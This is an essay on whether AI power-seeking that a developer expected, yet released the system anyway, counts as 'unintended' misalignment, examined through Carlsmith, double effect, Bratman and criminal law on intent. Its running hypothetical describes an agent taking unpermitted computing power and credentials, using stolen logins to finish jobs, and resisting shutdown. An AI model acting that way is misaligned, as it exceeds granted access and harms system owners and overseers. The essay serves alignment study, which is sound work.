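# When developers release AI they expect may misbehave: is the misbehavior "unintended"?

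## The question and the definition it comes from

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as the people who build them intend. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe begin with a failure of alignment. In these arguments, a capable system pursues objectives its designers did not intend, acquires money, computing power or access to further them, and resists shutdown. Writers on the subject call such behavior misaligned, and they usually define the term by somebody's intentions.

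That explanation fits cases where the behavior surprises the designers, but it fits less well when they expected it. A developer may think a new system is quite likely to seek power, sincerely wish that it would not, and release it anyway because a competitor is close behind. The developer's wish is a reason to call any resulting power-seeking unintended, but many people would hesitate to call it that because the developer expected it and still released the system.

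### Carlsmith's terms

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith raised this difficulty in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and one of the best-known cases for worrying about AI. It contains a six-premise argument that AI systems may permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith put the probability at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Four of his terms matter here.

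He starts with *intended* behavior. His report mostly sets aside the broad challenge of making AI go well for the world and focuses on making sure that AI systems behave as their designers intend. He grants that designers may have bad intentions, but argues that being unable to get their systems to behave as intended is a serious obstacle to good outcomes in general. He deliberately leaves "intended" vague, assuming that lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting legitimate shutdown are generally unintended, and discusses the ambiguities in the footnote.

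*Misaligned behavior* is unintended behavior that arises from problems with an AI system's objectives. Carlsmith gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market that fails because it wrongly predicts whether a share will go up or down. The designer didn't intend this failure, but it isn't misaligned behavior, because the system was trying to do what the designer wanted. Carlsmith compares misaligned behavior to an employee stealing from the company, and a failure of competence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

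He admits that he has no rigorous way to separate problems with objectives from other problems. In the trading example, the system has false beliefs about the share, so the designer would have done better if the system had been trying to *lose* money. Calling its behavior aligned therefore relies on a common-sense reading of what the designer had in mind. This half of the definition can stay rough here, because the difficulty for the present question is with the word "unintended".

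*Power-seeking* means active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power, such as money, computing resources, access or freedom from shutdown. Plenty of harmful misaligned behavior does not involve power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system is not trying to gain or keep power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations or fought off engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

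*Deployment* is the point at which a system moves out of development and testing into a position of real-world influence. Carlsmith treats it as a single moment for simplicity, though developers often widen access in stages. He calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system breaks out of its test environment and gains influence without anyone having released it. That term concerns whether the developer meant to release the system, which is a separate question from whether the developer intended what the system did afterwards. A company can launch a product on purpose without intending everything the product goes on to do.

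### Footnote 53

Carlsmith opens the footnote by saying that the relationship between "intended" and "foreseen", at different levels of probability, is unclear. He gives the good moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an example of behavior that designers intended without foreseeing. Its designers could not predict its every move, but they intended it to play well, and at that higher level they intended its good moves.

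In his next example, which is the opposite case, a designer thinks it "either somewhat or highly likely" that a system will seek power in ways the designer does not want, and deploys it anyway. Carlsmith thanks the researcher Katja Grace for pressing this type of case on him and refers the reader to her short post *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace 2020), about a businessman who knowingly trades away the distant future for a thriving firm.

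He counts such cases as unintended, though not unforeseen. He gives no argument for this choice, which he says "isn't particularly principled", and he doubts that anyone will find a principled way to draw the line. The missing justification matters to his later explanation of why anyone would deploy a dangerous system. Some of the decision-makers he describes misjudge the system, while others know or strongly suspect that it would seek power in some circumstances but cannot resist using it. If power-seeking by the second group's systems counted as intended, it would fall outside his definition of misaligned behavior.

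At the end of the footnote, Carlsmith also notes that designers' intentions may not cover every situation a system could encounter. For example, there may be no answer to whether a robot's designers intended it to react in a certain way to an asteroid impact, because nobody was thinking about asteroids. He suggests that "unwanted", or "would be unwanted", may work better in such cases.

Carlsmith doesn't use "unwanted" throughout because, he says, too many features of AI systems are unwanted in some sense, including plain limits on what they can do. He might want AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, to play even better than it does, or to help him find love. This objection is weaker than it looks, because he already excludes limits of capability by requiring that misaligned behavior come from problems with objectives. If "unwanted" replaced "unintended" and that requirement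 stayed, StarCraft games lost through lack of skill would not count as misaligned, just as the bad stock forecast doesn't under his own wording. The developer who expects power-seeking would then pose much less of a puzzle, because that developer plainly does not want it.

He rejects "catastrophic" for two reasons. First, it covers too much, because not all catastrophic behavior involves power-seeking or grows in the dangerous way that power-seeking can. Second, it excludes some of the events his argument is about. A system that quietly gains some access during testing may do no catastrophic harm by itself, and where many AI systems each hold some power, no single act of power-seeking has to be a catastrophe.

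Carlsmith returned to unclear intentions in a later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He writes that an AI has "gone rogue" when it engages in power-seeking behavior that neither its user nor its designer intended. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to do so, it has not gone rogue, since the cult intended this. For situations that the designers never considered, he proposes asking whether they would have strongly rejected the behavior after a little reflection. If a system's written rules turn out to imply, in some situation nobody thought of, that it should kill everyone, that behavior is unintended because the designers would have rejected it at once.

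The test works well for oversights but is less decisive when the developer has already reflected on the risk. Such a developer rejects the power-seeking itself but has agreed to release the system despite the risk of it.

### The word in other definitions

The difficulty matters more because Carlsmith's wording is not an oddity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the argument, calls Carlsmith's version a leading formulation and quotes the same definition from a 2025 restatement, which keeps the phrase "unintended behavior". He also cites other definitions, including one from Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. He finds a common idea in these definitions, that the goals or behaviors are "unintended or undesirable". For most purposes one can treat the two adjectives as interchangeable,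 but they may differ when a developer expects power-seeking and releases the AI anyway. Everyone agrees that the behavior is undesirable in that case, and the dispute is over whether it was unintended.

Recent safety documents use intention in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a misaligned system as one with a propensity for behavior that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A release that one developer has knowingly accepted may therefore still conflict with the intentions of everybody else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defines misalignment more narrowly, as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of the developers. This definition requires knowledge on the system's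 part but does not depend on what the developers knew.

Großmann (2026) makes the more general complaint, in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the person would have endorsed. These readings agree for most software failures, but they conflict when a developer expected power-seeking. Nobody instructed the system to seek power or would have endorsed it, but it was, to some degree, an expected consequence. Großmann also warns that unless the intention is fixed independently of the outcome, people can describe almost any harm as "unintended" once it has happened. He proposes judging a system against intentions settled in advance, which would stop a developer from changing the stated intention afterward but would not show which of the four readings is right.

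### Intended and foreseen: the two bombers

Philosophers use "intended" in a narrower sense that removes some of this ambiguity. A person intends a result if they aim at it, either as an end or as a means to an end. A person foresees a result if they expect it with some probability before acting, whether or not they aim at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example of two wartime pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and knows that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Both pilots cause the same number of deaths and are equally certain of them. Only the terror bomber intends the deaths, because his plan depends on them. The tactical bomber foresees them, but they do nothing to help him destroy his target.

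The pair is meant to illustrate the doctrine of double effect, the principle that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The doctrine has further conditions, so causing a harm can be impermissible even if the harm is only a side effect.

In this usage, being certain of a result does not make it intended. The tactical bomber is as sure of the deaths as the terror bomber but does not intend them. Regretting an intended result also does not make it a side effect. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life may wish there were another way, but still intends the amputation. A developer who says "we did not want this to happen" has therefore not quite answered the question, which also depends on whether the developer's plan made use of what happened. The same point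 counts against replacing "unintended" with "unwanted", since a developer that reluctantly built an agent to seize a rival's servers could regret the seizure and would still have intended it.

### A running case

In a hypothetical case, a lab has built a new AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. Before release, the lab estimates a 20% chance that within a year the agent will obtain computing power and login credentials that nobody granted it. The lab does not want this to happen, but it releases the agent anyway because a rival is three months behind.

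Suppose the agent does take the computing power and the credentials, because they help it pursue an objective the lab never meant it to have. This is power-seeking, and it comes from a problem with the agent's objectives, not from misreading its permissions the way the trading system misread the market. The lab did not design the agent to do this, but it had put the chance at 20% and released the agent deliberately. Whether the behavior counts as misaligned under Carlsmith's definition depends entirely on whether it was unintended.

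The 20% figure is near the lower end of what Carlsmith had in mind, and a reader who finds the case too easy can raise the figure to 90%. The lab's preferences are also more complicated than "does not want this" suggests. It would most like to release an agent that never seeks power, but it would rather release this agent, despite the risk, than hold it back and let the rival catch up. When the lab calls the power-seeking unwanted, it is comparing a release that goes badly with one that goes well, while a critic will compare the release with waiting, which the lab rejected.

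There are three main answers to whether the lab intended the power-seeking. The first is that it did not, because its plan would work just as well, and probably better, if the agent never sought power. The second is that the lab effectively intended the result by knowingly accepting the risk. The third is that "intended" and "unintended" are the wrong categories, because the outcome came from the choices of several parties and the competition between them more than from the aims of any one party.

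## The view that the misbehavior is unintended, because the developer's plan does not need it

Carlsmith counts expected power-seeking as unintended but gives no argument for doing so. One argument from the philosophy of action is that a developer intends only what its plan relies on. In the running case, the lab relies on customers adopting its agent before the rival's agent arrives, but not on its agent taking computing power and credentials. On this argument, the lab does not intend for the agent to take them, however likely it thought that was.

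### Bratman's three marks of intention

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman gives an influential account of this kind. He treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which usually start out sketchy. An intention requires people to work out the means, so someone who intends to move house in June has to find a flat and a van. It also rules out conflicting plans, so the same person can't renew their lease for another year. And it guides effort, so if the van company cancels, they look for another van. A desire need not do any of this, since a person can want to move for years, be free to go, and never act on it. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's later essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes such requirements as demands of rationality, so that anyone who ignores them is bad at planning.

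The lab's attitude to the power-seeking has none of these marks. If the lab intended the agent to obtain credentials, someone would have to work out which credentials, from whose systems, and how. A careful lab's security staff may well study those questions, but they do so to stop the agent from obtaining credentials.

The lab is also free to make plans that conflict with the power-seeking. It can decide to cancel any login that the agent obtains without permission, and nothing else in its release plan has to change. By contrast, a terror bomber can't consistently agree to evacuate the city the night before his raid, because the raid would then achieve nothing.

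As for effort, if six months pass and the agent has taken nothing, people at the lab are relieved and don't try another way of getting it to steal. A terror bomber who finds the streets empty, by contrast, has failed and will have to come back. This suggests a quick way to test whether someone intends an outcome: ask whether their plan would have at least partly failed without it. By this test the lab doesn't intend the theft, because its plan would have gone better without it.

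These answers don't depend on the 20% figure. Even at 90%, the lab would not have to work out how to bring about the power-seeking and would have no reason to try harder to produce it, so the power-seeking would still be a side effect. Thinking about the risk beforehand makes no difference either. Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* quotes Bratman's version of the tactical bomber case, in which the pilot attacks a munitions plant next to a school. The pilot has worried a great deal about the children and decided that destroying the plant is worth their deaths. Bratman thinks he still does not seem to intend to kill them.

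Carlsmith compares misaligned behavior to an employee stealing from the company, which also supports this view. A shop that hires fifty people for the Christmas season knows that a few will probably steal, and it may plan for the losses by setting money aside, but nobody would say that it intends the theft.

A critic can reply that the lab did more than predict the power-seeking. It weighed the risk, compared the release with waiting, and chose the release with the risk included. If people intend whatever they decide on, and the lab decided on the whole package, then the lab intended every part of it. The defender has to reject one of these two premises, and the first is the better one to reject. Someone who chooses a flat with a long commute has accepted the commute, but they don't aim to sit on trains, and they will take a faster route as soon as one opens. On this view, people intend only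 the parts of a chosen option that go on to pose problems for them to solve, exclude other plans and guide their effort. The drawback is that deciding to do something naturally seems the same as forming an intention to do it. Without this reply, though, almost no one who thinks carefully before acting could cause a side effect without intending it.

The conclusion also leaves open whether the lab causes the misbehavior intentionally. In the passage Di Nucci quotes, Bratman says he does not deny that the pilot kills the children *intentionally*. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman examines and rejects the usual assumption that a person must intend whatever they do intentionally. A defender of Carlsmith can therefore hold that the lab did not intend the power-seeking without having to object whenever someone says the lab caused it "intentionally". Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe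 suggest that people apply that word more readily to results they disapprove of.

Bratman's account does not excuse anyone. In a passage that The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, he says that he is mainly interested in the commonsense psychology of the two bombers, and that one can accept the distinction without giving it so much moral weight. Someone who thinks the lab acted terribly can therefore still agree that the power-seeking was a side effect.

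### AlphaGo and the reach of an intention

AlphaGo is the converse case, in which the designers intended strong play but did not foresee the particular moves. Their aim of strong play has all three of Bratman's marks of intention. They had to work out how to achieve it, they could not also accept a training method that made the program play badly, and they would have kept making changes if it had lost. They did not intend any particular move in this way, because they could not have predicted it.

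AlphaGo's designers intended its move under the description "whatever helps to win", but not under the description "a stone here". Intentions commonly depend on descriptions in this way. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan 1994) gives the example of a bomber who intends to bomb the civilians in a city but does not intend to bomb his cousins, because he does not know they are there. So a person can intend something without foreseeing it, and the lab's case shows that a person can also foresee something without intending it.

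However, a critic could use the AlphaGo example against the lab. The lab wanted its agent to complete long tasks and left the steps to the agent, much as AlphaGo's designers left the moves to AlphaGo. If "good play" includes moves that nobody foresaw, the critic may ask why "getting the job done" doesn't include using a stolen login to do it.

The answer depends on what the lab wanted. The rules of Go fix which moves are available, so any move that helps to win is an example of what the designers wanted. The lab wanted tasks finished within the access it had granted, so a job done with a stolen login does not count. But the lab can say this only if the limit was part of its plan. A stated limit was not part of the plan if the lab rewarded the agent for finished tasks, never checked how the agent finished them, and would have counted the stolen login as a success.

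A broad instruction can also cover a result that nobody named. Suppose a gang boss tells a gunman to shoot the first person through the door, and that person is the postman. The boss didn't mention a postman, but it would be absurd to call the postman's death a side effect of carrying out the order.

### The problem of closeness

The gunman's excuse would illustrate a problem for any view that limits intention to what a plan strictly needs. A person can make almost any harm look like a side effect by describing the plan carefully enough. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm seems too close to the person's means to be separate from them.

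*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes a classic example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Cave explorers let a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the entrance. Flood water is rising behind him, and the explorers can escape only by blasting him out with dynamite. Foot imagines them arguing that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thinks anyone who relies on the distinction between intended and foreseen harm should reject this excuse, but she admits they will struggle to say how to draw it.

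Jonathan Bennett, a critic of the doctrine of double effect, raised the same problem in the case of the terror bomber. Fischer and colleagues report his argument that the bomber only needs the civilians to *seem* dead until the war ends, so his plan would still work if they came back to life afterwards. The bomber can then say that he intended the appearance of death and merely foresaw the deaths. McMahan calls this the narrow conception of an intended means, and warns that people could use it to define their intentions so narrowly that very few killings would count as intended.

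Foot suggested counting anything very close to a person's aim as part of the aim, but it is hard to say how close is close enough. McMahan gives the example of a victim who can only stop a murderous attacker with a flame-thrower. Followers of Thomas Aquinas want to say that the victim intends to incapacitate the attacker and only foresees his death. But if the bomber can't claim to intend only that the civilians seem dead, because that is too close to killing them, then surely the victim can't claim to intend only to incapacitate the attacker, for the same reason.

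Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, tries to answer the objection but accepts that a workable criterion of closeness is extremely hard to specify. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys versions of the objection and concludes that the strongest may be an unsolved dilemma. O’Brien and Koons, in *Objects of Intention*, partly blame the planning theory of intention itself. They criticize a school of Catholic moral theory that combines this theory with the view that behavior has no character of its own apart from the agent's plan. They argue that the combination permits acts, such as elective abortion, that the school's members mean to forbid.

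Little of this affects the lab in the running case as it stands. Foot's explorers need the man out of the way, and they blow him up to achieve that. The lab's means is the release, and the taking of credentials is a separate event that may come months later or not at all. The taking does not contribute to the lab's success however it is described, so the lab does not need to describe it carefully. A critic could insist that a high enough probability makes the taking "close" to the release, but that is a different argument, about risk. *What have I done?*, an essay on the limits of double effect, rejects foresight as a test of what a person intends, even when combined with some degree of probability. It relies instead on the ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. By that standard, releasing a product is not the same action as breaking into somebody's servers.

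### An agent that earns more by misbehaving

The lab's position is much weaker if the lab profits from the misbehavior. Suppose it charges customers for each job the agent finishes, and many jobs stall because the agent lacks access to some system. The agent's objective puts finishing the job ahead of respecting permissions, so it uses logins that nobody granted it. As a result, it completes a third more jobs, and the lab collects a third more in fees.

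The lab could defend itself the way Bennett's bomber does when he says that the civilians only had to seem dead. It could say that it intended the agent to finish jobs, and perhaps to have access, but never intended the access to be unauthorized. If the owners of those systems had happened to grant permission in time, the lab would have earned just as much. That is true, but it makes the lab's defense no more convincing than the bomber's.

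*Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* offers a reply to such excuses. It argues that people often intend a whole causal process, including its specific parts, as their means. On that view, if the lab plans for the agent to earn fees in the way it actually does, and that process includes using other people's logins, the lab can't separate out that part and call it a side effect.

But the lab may not have such a plan. It might not know where the extra fees come from, in which case it can hardly be relying on the stolen logins. Even if it knew, that wouldn't show that it was relying on them. Di Nucci asks what happens if both bombers believe that killing the children and destroying the munitions would each weaken the enemy. He doubts that the doctrine of double effect can then explain the moral difference between them, and asks how two people with the same goal and beliefs come to have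 different intentions. His question is fair, but believing that something would be useful doesn't settle whether someone intends it. A pilot can believe that the children's deaths would help the war effort and still choose his target, route and bombs entirely to destroy the munitions plant. Similarly, a lab can believe that stolen logins will bring in money and still have a release plan that doesn't count on them.

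Some labs will fall in between. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the philosopher Lawrence Masek's proposal to define intention narrowly but distinguish side effects that motivate a person from those that do not. A lab might expect to break even on legitimate jobs and look forward to the extra fees. The stolen logins would then be a welcome side effect, and the lab would be quite unlike the reluctant developer Carlsmith had in mind. If the lab would have cancelled the release without the extra fees, it is hard to see the logins as anything but part of its means.

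A lab's response to a fix can show whether it intends the misbehavior. If an engineer offers a patch that stops the agent from using logins without permission, the lab whose agent steals for no benefit to the lab will install it at once, as long as it does not delay the launch. The lab with the profitable agent would lose a quarter of its fees by installing the patch. If it installs the patch anyway, the thefts were a side effect that it is willing to give up money to avoid. If it turns the patch down to keep the money, it is ruling out a plan because that plan conflicts with the thefts. If it also checks that new versions of the agent still get into the same systems, and looks for the cause when they don't, all three of Bratman's marks are present, and the lab intends the misbehavior even if everyone there wishes the money came from somewhere else.

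A lab can avoid the test by never asking for the patch. This may be the most realistic version of the case. It is also the hardest to classify, because nobody has made the decision that would show whether the plan depends on the misbehavior.

This is awkward for Carlsmith's definition. Two labs could release identical agents that steal identical logins, and the thefts would be misaligned behavior at the lab that wanted to stop them but not at the lab that relied on them. Carlsmith could accept this, since he allows that designers may have bad intentions. But then his view that the reluctant developer's case is "unintended" covers only developers who have no use for the power-seeking, and how profitable misbehavior might be depends partly on the market.

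### Quinn's direct and indirect agency

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to repair the doctrine of double effect without measuring closeness. He asks whether a person intends to affect the victim, rather than whether they intend the harm. In *direct* harmful agency, a person deliberately involves the victim in something because doing so serves the person's purpose, and the victim is harmed at least partly as a result. In *indirect* harmful agency, the person either intends nothing of this kind for the victim, or intends something that doesn't contribute to the harm. Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because it treats the victim as available for someone else's purposes.

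This resolves the case of Bennett's bomber. He may not strictly need the civilians to die, but he intends his bombs to hit them, which is enough to make his agency direct. It also rules out the profitable lab's excuse. If the lab is counting on its agent to use other companies' systems, it is deliberately involving those companies in its business, and they suffer for it through higher bills and exposed data. It doesn't matter that the lack of permission was of no use to the lab. If the agent's thefts bring the lab nothing, the lab has no purpose that involves the owners, so any harm to them comes through indirect agency.

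Quinn's repair still does not settle what to call the profitable agent's behavior. Someone must first show that the lab was counting on the stolen logins, because otherwise it did not *deliberately* involve their owners in anything. Quinn's distinction also classifies ways of harming people rather than intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him acknowledging that some of the harm his version counts against is arguably not intentional. A lab could therefore be guilty of direct harmful agency even if the harm was, strictly speaking, unintended. Finally, his test requires a victim, but an agent that copies itself to avoid shutdown may be seeking power before it has harmed anyone.

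Quinn's distinction has problems of its own. Fischer and colleagues describe Jack, who wants to ask Mary out in the library and gets Sam out of the way by lying to him about some music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the road there. Jack involved Sam for his own purposes, violated his right not to be deceived, and Sam died as a result, so Jack's agency counts as direct. If the definition required the harm to come from exactly the feature of the victim's involvement that was useful, the problem of closeness would return. What was useful to the terror bomber was that the civilians *seemed* dead, so his agency would not count as direct. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, defend a version of the distinction limited to harm that the person foresees. This excludes Jack, who had no idea that Sam would die, but it would not exclude a lab that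 has estimated the risk of misbehavior.

McMahan gives two cases that bear more directly on risk. In one, a man asks his rich uncle to go out in the rain and roll up the car windows, knowing there is a one-in-a-million chance of lightning, and lightning kills the uncle. In the other, the man does the same thing but hopes for the lightning, because he wants the inheritance. Quinn's basic definition counts both as direct agency. Quinn avoids condemning the innocent nephew by applying his principle only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the intention behind them. But asking an uncle to close a car window violates no rights, so the principle doesn't condemn the scheming nephew either.

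McMahan's own version drops the requirement about rights and depends on what the person believes. Agency is direct if someone intends to affect another person in a way they believe is enough, in the circumstances, to cause a significant harm or a high probability of one. If the nephew asks his uncle to go outside with no wish to harm him, his agency is not direct, because the risk is tiny. It is direct if he sends his uncle out hoping for lightning, since he then intends to expose him to the danger.

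The lab's customers are in a position like the uncle's. The lab intends them to run the agent on their own systems, because its business depends on that. If the lab believes that doing so carries a high probability of serious harm to them, its agency toward them is direct by McMahan's test, even when the agent's power-seeking earns the lab nothing. The same does not hold for outsiders whose servers the agent breaks into, because the lab intends nothing for them. McMahan also thinks that consent can cancel the usual objection to direct agency, so it would matter whether the customers knew about the risk when they signed up. He does not say how high the probability has to be. A 90% chance would presumably qualify and a one-in-a-million chance does not, but it is unclear whether the lab's 20% does.

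## The view that accepting a known risk is a way of intending it

By Bratman's tests, a lab that has no use for its agent's thefts does not intend them, even if it put their chance at 90%. Many people will find this too generous, because the lab saw that thefts were likely, could have avoided them by waiting, and went ahead anyway. An older tradition in philosophy and law holds that someone who knowingly accepts a result as a consequence of pursuing what they want has intended it, or has an attitude so close to intention that the difference hardly matters.

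Anyone who holds this view has to explain how likely a result must be for accepting it to count as intending it. Philosophers and judges have given very different answers.

### Bentham and Sidgwick

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham set out the idea in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He begins by separating an act from its consequences. You may intend to touch a man without intending to hurt him, he writes, and still hurt him. Likewise, the lab may intend to release its agent without intending the agent's later thefts.

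For Bentham, a consequence is *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it helped motivate the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional if it "was in contemplation, and appeared likely to ensue", but that prospect did not motivate them. Bentham draws the line in much the same place as Bratman, but he calls the results on both sides intentional.

Bentham's example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel fatally wounded during a stag hunt. Bentham imagines several versions of Tyrrel's state of mind. If Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, or thought there was no danger of it, the killing was unintentional. If he killed the king to rob the body, the killing was directly intentional, as a means. If he aimed at the stag and did not want to kill the king, but saw that "it was as likely he should kill the king as the stag" and shot anyway, Bentham calls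 the killing "intentional, but obliquely so".

The Tyrrel who shoots at the stag is in much the same position as Carlsmith's developer, because he gains nothing from the king's death and would be relieved to miss him. However, Bentham only gives examples where the king is in no danger or is as likely to die as the stag, and he doesn't classify the cases in between. The running case, with its 20% chance of power-seeking, may be one of them.

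About a century later, the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, proposed a broader use of the word for exact moral or legal discussion, which would count as intended "all the consequences of an act that are foreseen as certain or probable". He argued that we can't escape responsibility for a bad result we foresaw by pleading that we did not desire it, either for its own sake or as a means, because such results are "clearly chosen or willed by us". He classed desire separately, as motive, so a man who commits perjury to save his parent's life has a good motive but a wrong intention. On this view, the lab's sincere wish that its agent would behave is part of its motive and can't make the power-seeking unintended.

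The argument from responsibility to intention is weak because people can be responsible for results they didn't intend. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is responsible for the injury even if the danger never crossed his mind. We can therefore hold people responsible for side effects without calling those effects intended. Sidgwick himself admits that people mostly use "intention" for results the person wanted, and he recommends his definition because he thinks it is useful.

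His remark that we choose the foreseen results is harder to dismiss. The critic in the previous section argued the same way, that a lab which chose the whole package must have intended all of it. But his definition has odd results in ordinary life, since it implies that someone who takes a flat with a long commute intends to sit on trains.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal courts need a more definite answer than philosophers do, because a finding of intention can make the difference between murder and a lesser crime. Lawyers therefore grade fault partly by a person's attitude to the harm they cause. These grades are useful for judging the lab's attitude even if it has committed no crime.

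Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, defines four grades of culpability. A person causes a result *purposely* if causing it is their "conscious object". They cause it *knowingly* if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow from what they do. They cause it *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in their situation, given the purpose of their conduct and what they knew. They cause it *negligently* if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not.

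Elsewhere, the Code defines "intentionally" to mean only "purposely." Under that definition, the lab does not intentionally cause the thefts, even at 99%, because causing them is not its object. The Code still addresses Sidgwick's worry about responsibility. If the definition of an offense does not mention a state of mind, recklessness, knowledge or purpose is enough to convict. A prosecutor can therefore hold people to account for results they foresaw without having to claim that they intended them.

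English judges took a different approach. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the case of a man who had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that they could find the necessary intention if the man had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

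The Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, said that the words "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. The judge should have asked whether the father had foreseen serious injury as a virtual certainty. Under this test, he said, "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". So under English law a person can intend a harm they did not aim at, but only if they were almost sure it would happen.

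The English courts took almost forty years to settle on this threshold. In a 1961 case, a driver had killed a policeman who was clinging to his car, and the Lords thought it enough that he foresaw death or serious injury as likely. In 1975, they considered the case of a woman who had set fire to her romantic rival's house and killed the rival's children. Three of the five judges upheld her murder conviction, but each chose a different threshold. One required high probability, another only probability, and the third a serious risk. Lord Steyn said that this left the law of murder "in a state of disarray". Carlsmith's phrase "either somewhat or highly likely" covers the range of probabilities the three judges disagreed about.

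Lawyers also disagree about what virtual certainty shows. A commentary on *Woollin* recalls the earlier view that foreseeing a result is only evidence of intending it, except when the person thinks the result is inevitable. Lord Bridge illustrated the exception in 1985 with a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester. The man only wants to escape pursuit, and Manchester may be the last place he wants to go, but he surely intends to travel there. The example seems convincing because the flight is his means of escape, and Bratman would agree that he intends to take it. It is much less clear that he intends a side effect he is sure of, such as being cold when he arrives.

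Under the high threshold, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may not be guilty of murder, because he didn't foresee that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn accepted this result because the terrorist would still be guilty of manslaughter, for which a judge can impose a life sentence. A person may therefore receive the same punishment even if the death is not classed as intended.

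### Conditional intent and the Berlin street race

German courts come closest to treating an accepted risk as an intended result. They recognize a form of intention called conditional intent, or *dolus eventualis*, which does not require the person to think the result certain or even probable. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied it in a case about a Berlin street race.

Shortly after midnight on February 1, 2016, two drivers whom the court calls H. and N. pulled up side by side at a red light on the Kurfürstendamm, one of Berlin's main shopping streets, and agreed to race. They drove through red lights at more than twice the speed limit. At the last junction, where buildings hid the side street, H. ran the red light at 160 to 170 km/h and hit a car that had a green light, killing its driver. N. entered the junction almost level with H., at about 140 km/h, but did not hit the car.

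In February 2017, a Berlin court convicted both men of murder and sentenced them to life. According to Bautze's *Am Limit*, no German court had previously convicted street racers of murder rather than negligent killing. A year later, the BGH (2018) set the verdicts aside for two main reasons.

One reason was timing. The trial court had found that the men accepted the possibility of someone's death "at the latest" when they entered the junction, but by then neither could have avoided the crash. The BGH held that a person must have the intention while they can still affect the result by acting or failing to act.

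The other reason was the danger to the drivers themselves. Someone who knows that a crash could kill him too may well be trusting that there won't be one. The trial court had dismissed this possibility by assuming that people in powerful sports cars feel as safe as they would in a tank or a castle. The BGH replied that there is no such general rule about drivers and that the trial court had no evidence that these two felt that way.

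A different chamber in Berlin retried the men and, in March 2019, again convicted both of murder. This time the judges placed H.'s decision earlier, when he came out of the last bend and could see a red light about 250 meters ahead. He could still have braked, and he knew that he would not see any crossing cars in time, but he accelerated as hard as he could. The judges found that he had accepted the possible death of people in crossing cars for the sake of winning and feeling superior. He expected only light injuries himself, because the front of his modern car would hit the weaker side of another car, and he did not consider that he might hit a lorry.

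The BGH (2020) upheld H.'s conviction and restated the test for conditional intent. The person must recognize death as a possible and not entirely remote result of their act, and must approve of it or at least come to terms with it for the sake of their goal, even if it is unwelcome in itself ("an sich unerwünscht"). A person is merely negligent if they don't accept the result and they seriously trust, rather than vaguely hope, that it won't happen. German lawyers often sum up the difference as one between "so be it" and "it'll be all right". The danger of the act is important evidence of the person's attitude, but it doesn't decide the case alone.

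The court treated N. differently. His car had not killed the victim, so he could be guilty of that murder only if he and H. had shared a plan to kill. The BGH held that their shared plan to race was not enough. The trial court had also failed to show that H. could still have stopped by the time N. supposedly joined in the plan. At a third trial, in 2021, the Berlin court found that N. had also come to terms with causing a death by his own driving. Since his driving had not caused one, the court convicted him of attempted murder and sentenced him to 13 years. His last appeal failed in 2022. H.'s life sentence stood, and in December 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court, the BVerfG (2022), rejected his complaint against it. On the courts' final findings, the two men had the same attitude to the people in their way, and their sentences differed because only H. hit somebody.

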